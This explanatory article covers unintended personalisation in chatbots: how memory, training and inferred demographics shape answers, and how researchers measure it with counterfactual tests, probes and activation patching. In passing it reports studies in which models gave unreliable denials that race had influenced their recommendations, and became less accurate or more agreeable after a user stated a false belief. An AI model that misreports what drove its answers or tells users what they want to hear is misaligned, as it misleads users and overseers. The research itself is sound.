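# Unintended personalisation in conversational AI: how it emerges and which interaction patterns carry risk

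## What is unintended personalisation in a chatbot?

Unintended personalisation occurs when a chatbot tailors its answer to the person asking, but the developer did not intend this or the person did not ask for it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text how to write a plausible reply. Two people can ask the same chatbot the same question on the same day and get different advice. The difference is sometimes due to chance, because the wording and even the conclusions of a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. At other times, it results from who the two people are or seem to be.

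Personalisation in general is broader than the unintended kind, and mostly welcome. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), defines personalisation as a system adapting its behaviour to what it can access or infer about an individual user. A chatbot that gives different answers about mortgages and tulips doesn't meet this definition, because it is responding to the question rather than the person. The information about the person can be something they typed, something the product stored earlier, or something the model inferred.

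### Unintended by whom?

A developer can intend personalisation that the user never requested. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives an example in which a user who is angry about missed promotions asks for a resignation letter and plans to quit the next day. In the reply that OpenAI marks as correct, the assistant holds off on drafting the letter and reminds the user that they had earlier named a steady income and a new home as their top priorities. Simply supplying the letter counts as a violation.

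A user can also ask for personalisation and get a kind the developer did not intend. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to bear in mind that she expects interest rates to fall, then asks what the central bank has signalled, and the chatbot slants the facts towards her forecast. OpenAI did not intend this. Its *Model Spec* says that the factual part of an answer to an objective question should not change with the user's phrasing, and that personalisation should never override any rule above the document's lowest tier.

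In other cases, neither the user nor the developer seems to have wanted the effect. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, had 1,000 US adults write prompts seeking advice on spending and investing, and put them to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They then added a randomly chosen gender label, such as "I am a man", to the prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender. GPT-5.2 recommended a higher share of diversified stock funds when the same prompt had a male label than when it had a female one. Nobody had asked for advice based on gender, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* calls for equal treatment of all demographics. Labels for race left the recommendations essentially unchanged.

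It is hard to establish what either developers or users intend. Developers publish general policies but rarely state their aims for a particular answer, and OpenAI concedes that its deployed models do not yet fully match its policy. Users who did not ask for personalisation may feel anything from indifference to objection. In a study from spring 2025, *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues found that 68% of active ChatGPT users did not know the product kept a bank of memories about them. These people cannot have asked for answers that draw on it, though some might be pleased to get them.

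In the same study, 800 people pasted standard questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. On most of the seven questions that asked for recommendations, the answers varied between users more than a separate group of respondents said they wanted. The researchers measured variation by how many of a person's recommendations fell outside the five most common ones. Random variation also raises that figure, so personalisation may exceed what people want by less than the results suggest.

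### Other names for the same thing

"Unintended personalisation" is not a settled technical term, and papers on the subject use several others. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) proposed "implicit personalization" for cases where a model infers a user's background from how they phrase a question and fits the answer to it. For example, if a user asks "What color is a football?", the model may infer from the American spelling that the user is American and answer "brown", whereas the spelling "colour" suggests a British user and the answer "black and white". An answer that made no such inference would mention both balls. The paper notes that earlier work had studied this behaviour under various names, sometimes as an improvement and sometimes as bias or flattery. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu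 and Le, 2026) applies the term specifically to demographic cues from users who have never stated an identity.

Research on chatbots with memory tends to use the term over-personalisation, which means using personal information where it is irrelevant or makes the answer worse. The benchmark *OP-Bench* (2026) lists one form of this as inserting memories or profile details into an answer that does not need them. Another benchmark, *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), adds bringing up a preference so often that the user tires of it, and revealing a private fact in the wrong setting. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "unintended behavioral effects".

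These terms overlap but have different meanings. Implicit personalisation refers to how the tailoring comes about, whether or not it is a fault, and most people who get the football answer that suits their country will be content with it. Over-personalisation is a fault by definition, and it can occur even when the user has stated the relevant fact openly. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues found that bias and personalisation are difficult to tell apart in practice. The models they tested gave racially stereotypical recommendations whether users had disclosed their identity deliberately or only revealed it through cues. Unintended personalisation can therefore be harmless, useful or damaging.

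### How an answer comes to depend on the user

A language model produces its reply a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it, which is called the context. The context includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and anything else the product has added, but the user normally sees only the conversation. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay fixed during a chat. So when two people use the same version of a chatbot, any systematic difference between the model's answers to them must come from the context.

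Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It’s (Getting) Personal*, a briefing from the Center for Democracy & Technology, note that developers do sometimes train part of a model further to suit a customer. Developers usually do this for an organisation or a field of work, and seldom for one person.

A chatbot can recall what someone typed two messages ago because the software sends the earlier messages, whole or in summary, back to the model as context with each new one. Memory works in the same way across conversations. Sampson and Bogen explain that the product stores chat logs, summaries or single facts and later supplies some of them to the model as text. The model's weights do not change. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, this material can include past chats, saved notes, files and connected email, and the sources ChatGPT may list under an answer do not necessarily cover every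 factor that shaped it.

Identical weights do not guarantee even-handed answers, because training has already shaped how the model responds to what the context reveals. After the first round of learning from text, developers usually train a model on human ratings. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to give answers a score. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The standard method then treats the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

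P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

If the two scores are equal, the chance is one half, and it rises as A's lead grows. In the next stage, the chatbot writes several answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Any details about the user are part of the prompt x, and each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. As Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, a chatbot learns to answer two groups differently if the reward model scores a warm tone higher when the prompt names one group and a direct list higher when it names the other. The standard procedure doesn't check one group's answers against the other's. In their experiments at Meta, such training raised the overall quality of answers but also widened the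 gaps in quality between demographic groups. A developer who is only trying to improve answers can therefore widen these gaps unintentionally.

### Three routes, one mortgage question

Two people want to know whether to choose a fixed or a variable mortgage. A fixed rate keeps the monthly payment the same for an agreed period, while a variable rate moves with the market, so the payment can rise or fall.

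Ruth never gives her age, but she mentions remembering the interest rates of the early 1980s and lays out her message like a letter. The model infers from these cues that she is past sixty, so its answer leans towards the fixed rate and mentions protecting a retirement income. This is implicit personalisation. A human adviser would also want to know her age, because it matters for a mortgage, but would ask her. Ruth does not know that the answer relies on a guess, so she cannot correct it if she is actually fifty-five and plans to work for another fifteen years.

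Daniel's mortgage question is a single line with no cues in it. But some months ago he asked the same chatbot for help with an overdue bill, and the product saved a note that he worries about money. The note enters the context along with his question, and the chatbot steers him to the fixed rate and hardly describes the alternative.

The developer arguably intended that, up to a point. Memory features exist so that such notes can inform later answers, and a man on a tight budget has good reason to want steady payments. But the worry may have passed, and a system can select a note merely because its subject is close to the question. Wang, Wu and colleagues built a set-up to imitate a chatbot with memory, which retrieves the three stored passages closest in meaning to the user's question. A note about an unpaid bill will be close in meaning to a question about a mortgage even if the bill has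 since been paid.

Now suppose Ruth asks again, in one plain line from a new account, and gets the reply anybody would get. It includes the sentence "If a jump in payments would keep you awake at night, a fixed rate may suit you better." Ruth does lie awake over bills, and she thinks the sentence was written for her. The system has adapted nothing, so no personalisation has taken place under Akbulut and colleagues' definition. Her belief that the answer was tailored to her is perceived personalisation. It matters because she may act on the advice as though someone had weighed her circumstances. In her first conversation, she could easily have made the opposite mistake and taken a tailored answer for a general one.

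Ruth and Daniel are invented, and the results from Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that Ruth's case would be hard to isolate among real users. Gender labels explained about a third of the gap between men and women in the recommended share of diversified stock funds. The other two thirds came from what men and women had written, and persisted when both carried the same label. Some of that may reflect gendered cues in the wording, and some may be the chatbot responding to what was asked, since a person who writes that losses frighten her has in effect asked a different question from one who writes that he wants growth. Whichever explanation holds, in simulations of people who followed the advice throughout their lives, average wealth at age 60 was around 5% higher with prompts written by men.

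### Personality, and why people want tailoring

Personalisation is easy to confuse with personality, the character or voice that a system presents. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, distinguishes the two in *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems*. A chatbot that greets everyone with a joke has a personality. If it drops the jokes for Daniel because of the note about money, it has personalised its manner. The two can overlap, as when a system adopts an English accent for a user whose internet address is in London.

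The confusion causes the most trouble with flattery. The Future of Privacy Forum lists flattery among the risks of personality, while Wang, Wu and colleagues count excessive agreement among the effects of personal context. Both classifications make sense, because a system can praise everybody's work without knowing anything about them, but it needs some sign of a particular user's opinion to side with it.

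Developers have good reasons to keep building personalised systems. A tutor is more useful if it tracks what the pupil has already mastered, and someone planning a trip over several evenings does not want to start again each time. But demand for personalisation depends heavily on the task. When Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people, 66% wanted a personalised answer to "What should I make for dinner tonight?" and only 21% wanted one to a request for a short piece of Python code.

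General answers can also serve some users poorly. When participants in the companion study asked ChatGPT to recommend cuisines, it suggested Italian and Mexican to 378 of 387 and Ethiopian to four. Black respondents and women wanted more tailoring to demographic traits than white respondents and men did, but they also worried more about stereotypes. The researchers call this a double bind, because an answer tailored to a group may repeat a stereotype about it, while a general answer may suit other people instead.

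## What would an impartial answer be, and how is departure from it measured?

An answer can only be called tailored in comparison with another answer, and the usual comparison is with an impartial baseline. In experiments, the baseline is the answer the same model gives to the same question with no information about the user. As an ideal, it is the part of an answer that should not vary between users. These can differ because an answer written for nobody in particular may still suit some people much better than others.

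### What should stay the same

Impartial answers can differ in wording. In the mortgage case, impartiality plausibly requires the chatbot to give Ruth and Daniel the same facts and the same range of options, and to judge what they do by the same standard.

The facts are the easiest to agree on. Payments on a variable rate can go up, and leaving a fixed deal early often incurs a charge, whoever is asking and whatever they hope to hear. The range of options is harder, because a recommendation can reasonably depend on circumstances. Daniel's tight budget may justify recommending the fixed rate, but not leaving out the variable rate, because he can't weigh an option he hasn't heard about. Conduct should also be judged consistently. If both ask whether it would be all right to leave a personal loan off the mortgage application, and the chatbot tells Ruth it would be dishonest but tells Daniel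 it would be understandable, it is holding them to different standards.

Tone and detail can vary while all of this stays fixed. Ruth might get full paragraphs with every term explained, while Daniel might get a few lines focused on monthly payments. The chatbot can also be gentler about the loan with someone who is anxious, as long as its verdict is the same.

Demir and colleagues use a stricter standard, counterfactual invariance, for questions where the user's race or gender doesn't affect what a correct answer needs. Changing the group named in the prompt should leave the model about equally likely to give any particular combination of conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Only the wording may differ. Including tone makes sense because a patronising answer can do harm even when its content is accurate. Under this standard, a model could give Daniel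 a short answer because he asked for one, but it could not give women a softer answer because they are women.

Before measuring anything, researchers have to decide when a difference in race or gender matters to the answer. Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They labelled whether the difference matters in each pair, using a policy they developed with domain experts. A different policy would have produced a different count of failures from the same answers.

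### Changing one thing and asking again

The standard method is counterfactual comparison, which means asking the same question while changing only the information the model is given about the user. To test whether the saved note affects the mortgage advice Daniel gets, a researcher asks the model his question once with the note in the context and once without it. The model version, the developer's instructions and the settings stay the same.

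Comparing one answer given with the note to one given without it proves little, because a model's output is partly random. If a model recommends the fixed rate half the time whatever it is told about the user, two of its answers will disagree half the time. So the researcher asks each version many times and compares how often the answers recommend each rate. Suppose 55 of 100 answers recommend the fixed rate without the note and 85 of 100 do with it. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the researcher can shuffle the labels "with note" and "without note" among the 200 answers thousands of times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by 30 percentage points or more. Here that would almost never happen. With only five answers of each kind, chance could easily produce a split of three against four.

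Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, applied the method at OpenAI to real prompts from ChatGPT users, changing only the user's first name. One of their examples shows why random variation matters so much. A user asks for five simple projects for "ece", which could stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the model picks each reading half the time, regardless of the name. In a quarter of random pairs, the woman will get the education projects and the man the engineering ones. Each such pair looks like a stereotype, although the name had no effect. Another quarter will show the reverse, so the researchers subtract one from the other:

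net rate = P(stereotyped pairing) − P(reversed pairing)

In this example the net rate is zero, as it should be. Across random English prompts, the researchers found harmful gender stereotypes at a net rate below 0.1%. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks and exceeded 2% when an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote stories.

The comparison also needs a judge, which can itself be biased. Eloundou and colleagues used a language model to rate the pairs of answers. When the prompt stated which group had received which answer, the model labelled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. They got more sensible ratings by hiding the groups and having the model identify which answer a stereotype would assign to each group. Its ratings then agreed closely with people's on gender, but less well on race.

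Changing the name does not capture differences in how groups of people write or what they ask about, which accounted for most of the gap in the financial advice study by Choukhmane and colleagues. It also works best on the first message of a chat. If the chatbot's first reply changes, the user might have written something different next, so nobody can replay the rest of the conversation fairly.

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Eloundou and colleagues found that stereotyping was roughly three to twelve times lower in finished models than in the same models before reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards preferred answers. Demir and colleagues found that this kind of training widened the gaps in quality between groups. The two studies tested different models, but both results could hold for a single model, because an answer can be free of stereotypes and still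 be less thorough.

A difference from the baseline is not necessarily a fault. *ConMem* (2026), a method for testing memory features, compares answers with and without one stored memory and classifies the memory's effect as useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to check that memory helps enough. When a question depends on knowing the user, the answer without user information is the worse one. Without any conversation history, every model in that study passed under 3% of 1,000 such questions.

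### Traits the user never stated

It is easy to add or remove a name or a note. Ruth's case is harder, because the model guessed her age from how she wrote. Jin and colleagues describe such cases with a causal model. The user's text x carries a meaning s, and cues in the text may also lead the model to infer a background b, such as "British" or "over sixty". The response y can depend on both. Implicit personalisation takes place if changing b alone would change the distribution of responses:

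P(y | do(b = b₀)) ≠ P(y | do(b = b₁))

Here "do" means forcing b to take a value while leaving everything else unchanged. This is difficult because b does not appear in the text. If it exists at all, it is a pattern in the model's internal activity, and in 2024 Jin and colleagues considered finding that pattern and setting it directly to be beyond current research. Researchers have since made progress on this. *Reading Between the Prompts* reports steering a model's internal representation of the user towards the identity the user had stated.

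Jin and colleagues address the problem with "indirect intervention". They take a question written in the style of one background and rewrite it in the style of another, keeping the meaning the same. They give both versions to the model for many such questions and test whether the paired responses differ by more than chance would explain. If the responses have numerical scores, they compare the average difference with the averages they get by randomly flipping the signs of the individual differences. For free text, they score how similar the two responses in each pair are and test whether the typical score falls below a set threshold.

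The method assumes that rewriting a prompt preserves its meaning, which is not guaranteed. It also cannot show that the model inferred anything about the user. A model might answer "black and white" after reading "colour" only because those words tend to occur together in British writing. The user gets the same answer either way, but a developer trying to prevent it would need to know which explanation is right. For free text, the result also depends heavily on the similarity threshold, because even two answers to the same prompt will not match perfectly.

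The researchers tried the method on models from 2023 and earlier, in three settings. In the first, all seven models gave different answers to questions in American and British English. In the second, the models wrote essays from prompts in standard American English, African American English and the English of second-language learners, and an automated scorer graded the essays. The researchers reported a disparity in only one model, Alpaca, but five of the other six also had at least one difference that passed the paper's threshold for significance. Those differences were small and did not consistently favour one kind of English. In the third, the user professed a belief, such as that the earth is flat, and then asked about something else, such as whether vaccines cause autism. Six of eight models, including GPT-4, were at least seven percentage points less accurate after a false belief than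 after a true one.

Finding an effect does not settle whether it is acceptable. For that, Jin and colleagues propose questions from three traditions in moral philosophy:

- Consequentialism: does the tailored answer do more good than the general one, for whom, and over what period?
- Deontology, which is concerned with duties: does using the trait break a law or regulation, such as a rule against discrimination?
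- Contractualism: would people accept the practice after discussing it, and do users know about it and consent?

Ruth's mortgage answer does badly on the consent test, and whether it benefits her depends on whether the guess about her age is right. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues point out that US law prohibits discrimination in advertising for housing and financial services, but that nobody yet knows how these rules apply to chatbots. The tests can also conflict. Confirming a user's false beliefs may satisfy him but leaves the people he then misinforms worse off.

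### Where personalisation ends and bias begins

These questions depend on what fairness requires, which is disputed. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023) studied this dispute in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, using suggested replies to messages. They contrast two common assumptions: that a system should behave identically for different social groups (invariance), and that it should respond to their differences (adaptation). Asked what they expected, people who favoured adaptation cited social norms, cultural differences and the way speakers adjust to one another. Those who favoured invariance thought adaptation was unnecessary or too difficult for a machine, or worried about false assumptions.

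Kantharuban and colleagues judge whether a model should take race into account by what the user appears to want. They treat "keep in mind, I am Black" as a request to do so, but not the mention of a volunteer job with an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. A well-behaved model should therefore adjust its answer only in the first case. To test this, they generated about 120,000 requests for university and neighbourhood recommendations and sent them to seven models. They then used US government statistics to calculate the average share of the user's own racial group in the recommended places.

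The models did not keep to that boundary. Explicit statements had the largest effect, but hints such as the volunteer job also shifted the recommendations towards the user's presumed race. Dialect alone had little effect. When the researchers asked afterwards whether race had played a part, the models' denials were unreliable. GPT-4o recommended neighbourhoods that were on average 12.5% Black when it had no information about the user's race. For Black users, the figure was 35.6% when it acknowledged considering race and 15.9% when it did not. The 3.4-point difference between 15.9% and the 12.5% baseline is modest, but users cannot discover it by asking the model.

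Users who want their identity taken into account have consented to a model using it, but they can still get a stereotype. Kantharuban and colleagues found that models tended to emphasise science and engineering programmes to students who said they were Asian, and agricultural programmes to those who said they were Black. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users contained only 7.8% of the Black population of the three cities in the study. PsyPost's *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious stereotypical advice* reports on a Virginia Tech study of how models change their advice when a user says they are autistic. Someone who discloses this may well want help that fits, but that doesn't mean they want more timid advice.

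Users' own preferences don't provide a clear rule either. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues suggest that people may want a chatbot to reflect their culture when it recommends food but not when it recommends jobs, though their survey only partly supports this. Dinner ranked first among the questions people wanted tailored, but advice on answering a job interview question was a close second, at 63%. But when 1,200 respondents wrote their own rules for a chatbot, the most common theme, from 22%, was that it should not personalise work or professional topics. Another 9% wanted personalisation only for work. *Personalization in Practice*, an earlier version of the study, also reports that 18% asked for tailoring on food.

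One way to reconcile these answers is to ask what the tailoring is based on. A candidate preparing for an interview may want advice that draws on her career but not on her race. The survey fits this reading, since Black respondents wanted race taken into account for about 17% of questions and white respondents for 11%, while people wanted some kind of personalisation for far more.

### Tests without a user

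Developers and researchers mostly test models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions given to a model one at a time, with no memory and no user. *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compares such offline tests with the answers people get in their own accounts. The account answers apparently came from the same 800 people as in the double-bind study, half of them ChatGPT users and half Gemini users. Of the 13 prompts, nine asked for recommendations, two came from MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge) and two came from a test of moral judgement. For the offline comparison, the researchers repeatedly gave the same prompts to the underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

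Answers from real accounts were more varied than those from the offline models on all nine recommendation questions. When asked to recommend companies, the offline models named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in real accounts. This partly answers the earlier worry that differences between users might be due to chance, because the repeated offline answers show how much variation chance produces. But a consumer product also adds its own instructions and features, which could make answers more varied even for someone with a new account. Asking the same question repeatedly from blank accounts would separate the product's effect from the user's.

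The researchers also simulated users by giving the models either old conversations or a short profile before the test questions. With ten simulated users of each kind, scores on 514 MMLU questions varied more than when the researchers simply reran the test. Gemini scored lower with every simulated user than in any of the offline runs. The spread was comparable to the 3.7 points separating the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard, and the researchers conclude that personalisation could reorder such rankings. That would happen only if models react differently to the same users, which would take more than two models to establish. Some of the variation may also not be personalisation, because some simulated users had randomly chosen past conversations, and any long stretch of irrelevant text might distract a model.

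The researchers are nonetheless right that a score from an offline test applies to a situation that few users are in. They give the example of an educational chatbot that passes its safety tests, then builds up months of history with a child. They recommend adding simulated users to benchmarks and giving outside researchers access to anonymised or realistic synthetic profiles.

However, simulated users can overstate personalisation. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues repeated Kantharuban and colleagues' method of adding "Keep in mind that I am Black" and similar statements. GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Black Panther* to 100% of simulated Black users and 6% of simulated white users. In the real accounts, half of which belonged to Black participants, ChatGPT recommended it to one person in 400. Most differences by race or gender in the real accounts were not statistically significant. Both chatbots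 did recommend different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini's suggestions for credit cards and neighbourhoods also differed by gender. There was preliminary evidence that the cards it suggested to men had slightly higher fees.

Answers differed a good deal from person to person but not much between groups. Benchmarks without a user miss the individual variation, and those that bluntly state the user's identity exaggerate the group differences. Both findings date from spring 2025. ChatGPT has since begun to draw on users' full conversation history, which may have changed the results.

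### Does an answer for nobody assume somebody?

One objection to all these comparisons is that an answer given without user information is not neutral either. The model has to fill the gaps, and it may default to the kind of person most common in its training text. Kantharuban and colleagues found evidence of this. The neighbourhoods GPT-4o recommended were on average 39.2% white when it had no information about the user's race, and 39.3% white for white users. White users therefore got much the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, while everyone else had to disclose more to get an answer that took them into account.

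This evidence assumes that a higher share of the user's own race is a better fit, but many people choosing a university or a home will not want that. The same researchers warn against this assumption when they discuss stereotyping. The near-uniform cuisine recommendations in the double-bind study are stronger evidence, because participants said they wanted more tailoring than they got.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat the answer given without user information as the ideal. It is a weaker reason not to use that answer as a baseline, since change can be measured from any starting point. Researchers can also skip the baseline and compare Ruth's answers directly with Daniel's. But they cannot treat distance from the baseline as a measure of harm. If the baseline already suits one group, answers to people in other groups may have to differ more from it to serve them equally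 well.

A general answer would serve the person asking better if it stated its assumptions. One answer to Jin and colleagues' football question does this by mentioning both balls and letting the reader choose. A mortgage answer could state that it assumes a steady salary and 25 years to repay, and explain what changes for someone close to retirement. The assistant could also ask for the missing facts first, though this would make the exchange longer.

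## How do chatbots work out who is asking without being told?

Chatbots learn to guess who is writing as a by-product of learning to predict text, because who wrote a sentence is a good clue to what comes next. If a message begins "My mum and I spent a fortnight in", the writer is probably British, so "Cornwall" is more likely to follow than "Vermont".

A model can learn to infer a writer's background without being told who wrote each passage in its training data. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce prediction errors, and using clues about the writer's background reduces those errors. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, give this as a reason to expect models to be highly sensitive to how users write, since gender, race and place of origin all influence people's language.

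What the model picks up is held in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every piece of text. To find out whether such a list, h, contains information about the user, researchers train a simple classifier called a linear probe. For each group g, such as "male" or "female", the probe computes

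score(g) = w_g · h + b_g

and picks the group with the highest score. It learns the values of w_g and b_g from examples where the right answer is known. If the probe then does well on new conversations, the activations must contain the information in a fairly simple form.

Kearney and colleagues describe earlier probes that recovered writers' age and gender from reviews and social media posts. Other researchers reported that a version of Llama 2 contained a "user model" that included the user's age, gender and ethnicity. But they had trained their probes on conversations that a language model invented to fit particular kinds of people, and these probably contain more obvious cues than real conversations. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the activations could contain a trace of the user's age that has no effect on the advice.

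### From a hobby to an answer

*Reading Between the Prompts* follows cues from the user's message to the model's reply. In one example, a user tells Google's Gemma 2 that he is a man and later talks about clothing design, a hobby stereotypically associated with women. The researchers then add the words "I think the gender of this user is" and record the model's activations at that point. They apply a probe to these activations, having trained it on introductions in which users either stated their identity or gave no information about it. They also check which ending the model gives the highest probability. Finally, they drop the added words and ask for something that could reveal the model's assumption, such as advice or a story about the user.

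They did this with 14,000 conversations built from templates, covering 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socio-economic status. After an introduction, the simulated user asked about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits for six rounds. The three models were small and had open weights, so anyone can download them and inspect their activations.

When the hobbies and other topics clashed with the user's stated gender, Gemma's advice and stories mentioned the stereotyped gender more often. The increase ranged from 7.8% to 26.3% of answers, depending on the genders involved. In Llama 3.1, the probe pointed to the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases, but the answers showed no consistent shift towards it, so an internal guess doesn't always affect the reply.

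The effect on the activations could be much larger when users said nothing about their identity. The probe classified Gemma's user as Asian 7.4% of the time after neutral conversations and 98.8% of the time after conversations full of stereotypically Asian content. For Llama, the rate rose from zero to 24.6%. When asked for a story about "a cultural festival from my culture", Llama in one case wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

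However, when the simulated user asked a question like "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers.

These figures may overstate how much a model infers about the user in an ordinary chat. The added sentence prompts the model to guess, and it may infer less without that prompt. Also, few people mention six stereotypes in a row.

### Measuring the signal

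Yan and colleagues tested whether a model's internal response to cues about the user predicts how much its answer changes. They had GPT-4o write matched pairs of conversations. One version contained cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang phrase "no cap" or playground games, and the other had neutral remarks in the same places. Neither stated the user's race, gender or age, and both ended by asking for five film recommendations. Each of nine groups had 50 pairs: three races, two genders and four age bands. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered the requests.

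The researchers scored the change in two ways, by comparing the plots of the recommended films and by counting how many more of the films GPT-4o associated with the group in question. Cues for Black users and for children shifted the recommendations of all five models on at least one score. Cues for white users had no significant effect on any model, perhaps because the models' default recommendations already suited a white user.

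To find where the cues took effect, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the neutral conversation again but replaced the activations at one layer with those from the cued conversation, at the last position before the answer starts. They then checked how far this moved the model's predictions for the start of its answer:

effect of layer = 1 − D(patched, cued) / D(neutral, cued)

Here D measures how much two sets of predictions differ. A value of 1 means replacing the activations at this single layer fully reproduced the effect of the cues, and 0 means it made no difference.

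Using the ten layers with the largest effects, they calculated the strength of the signal for each pair:

signal = ‖A(cued) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

A is the list of activations, treated as a vector, and the bars denote the vector's length. The signal is therefore the size of the change the cues cause, relative to the size of the activations that the film request produces on its own.

The recommendations often changed more when the signal was stronger. The correlation reached r = 0.87 for Asian cues in Llama 3, so the signal accounted for about three quarters of the variation in how much the film plots changed. For Black cues, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the models. It was close to zero for several age groups and never exceeded 0.34 for white cues.

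Some correlation is expected, because the model computes its answer from these activations and the researchers chose the layers that most affected the answer's opening. But patching shows that these layers can change the output, which a probe cannot show. Removing the signal also weakened the effect of some cues.

It is less clear whether the signal represents the user's identity or the topic of the conversation. A conversation that mentions Kwanzaa is partly about Black culture, so the model could recommend films on that subject without representing the user as Black. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

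### When cues combine

Real users often reveal several traits at once. Yan and colleagues therefore also tested conversations with two cues for one trait and two for another, such as race and gender. They compared these with versions in which neutral remarks replaced one of the two sets. Write v_R for the change in activations due to the race cues alone, v_G for the change due to the gender cues alone, and v_RG for the change due to both. The researchers looked for the weights α and β that gave the best fit to

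v_RG ≈ α v_R + β v_G

The signals largely added up, though not exactly. With exact addition, both weights would be 1 and the error would be zero. For race and gender in Llama 3, the weights averaged 0.84 and 0.80. Across all models and pairs of traits, the error averaged about 35% of the length of the combined signal, compared with 56% when the researchers used only one of the two single signals.

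The changes in the recommendations did not simply add together. With both sets of cues, the change in film plots was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the two separate changes. If race cues alone moved the answer by 10 units and gender cues alone by another 10, both together would move it by about 12 to 14. The experiment doesn't establish why. A list of five films may have limited room for change, or the part of the combined signal that the two single signals don't explain may affect the recommendations.

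Adding up the results of audits that test one trait at a time would overstate the total effect on someone who reveals two traits. The effect of one trait can also depend on the other. In Llama 3, using Black cues instead of white ones raised the share of race-associated films by 26 percentage points when the user also seemed female, but by 10 points when the user seemed male. An audit of race that used only male-seeming users would miss most of the effect on women.

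Such interactions were uncommon and differed between models. The combined effect of two sets of cues almost never exceeded the sum of their separate effects, so these results give little reason to fear that traits which seem harmless separately will become harmful together. But the study covered only film recommendations, and checking other uses would take many more tests, because its nine groups form 26 pairs across different traits and 24 combinations of race, gender and age.

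### Real conversations contain weaker cues

Conversations written to contain cues will probably reveal more about the user than ordinary ones. Kearney and colleagues instead used 8,011 real conversations from a dataset called PRISM. The 1,396 participants had chatted with various language models and reported their own age, gender, ethnicity and other traits. The researchers placed each conversation before questions about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered as if the same user were continuing the chat. The researchers designed the questions so that the user's identity should not affect the answer.

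In some of these areas, responses differed significantly between Black and white users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. Both models recommended lower starting salaries to non-white users than to white users with the same job offer and qualifications. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men. However, the largest average salary gap was just over $400 a year.

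Differences this common can still be small. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers measured the probability of each answer, and with thousands of conversations even a slight change in probability can be statistically significant. They also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence is most likely to show.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, largely repeated the experiment with three other open models, added 26,521 conversations from a second dataset, and recorded the models' actual answers. Where groups differed significantly, the gap in recommended salary between the two furthest apart averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. In the other areas, the gap was at most about 2.5 answers in 50. Recommended salaries varied much more between individual conversations, by up to $20,000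 depending on which one came before the question.

The models also had trouble identifying the users. The researchers asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to infer seven traits from the PRISM conversations, and it did better than always guessing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency. Probes on two of the smaller models generally did better than simple guessing, but not by enough to be reliable. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, which three of the four researchers also wrote, a probe classified nearly all of Gemma's users as Asian after stereotypical content. The models and probes differed, but a likely reason for the contrast is that real conversations contain fewer stereotypes.

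The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's traits did. Models recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or job hunting. Some links are hard to explain. For example, models were more likely to tell users to see a doctor after conversations about pets.

What people talk about can create differences between groups even if the model never infers who belongs to which group. Younger participants talked more about job hunting, and they received slightly lower salary recommendations on average. Kearney and colleagues found lower recommendations for older people instead, so the direction of these small gaps may depend on the model.

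But topic is only part of the explanation. Gemma 3's salary recommendations differed by about $1,680 on average between two people who had discussed different topics, and by about $1,500 between two who had discussed the same topic. Whether the two belonged to the same group made almost no difference. Controlling for topic reduced the statistical influence of demographic traits by only about 14%. Much of the variation must come from other features of the conversations, or from differences within the broad topics.

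The mortgage answer Ruth got may not depend on a guess about her age either. Her mention of interest rates in the early 1980s may be enough to make the chatbot more likely to warn about rising rates.

### Different cues for the same identity

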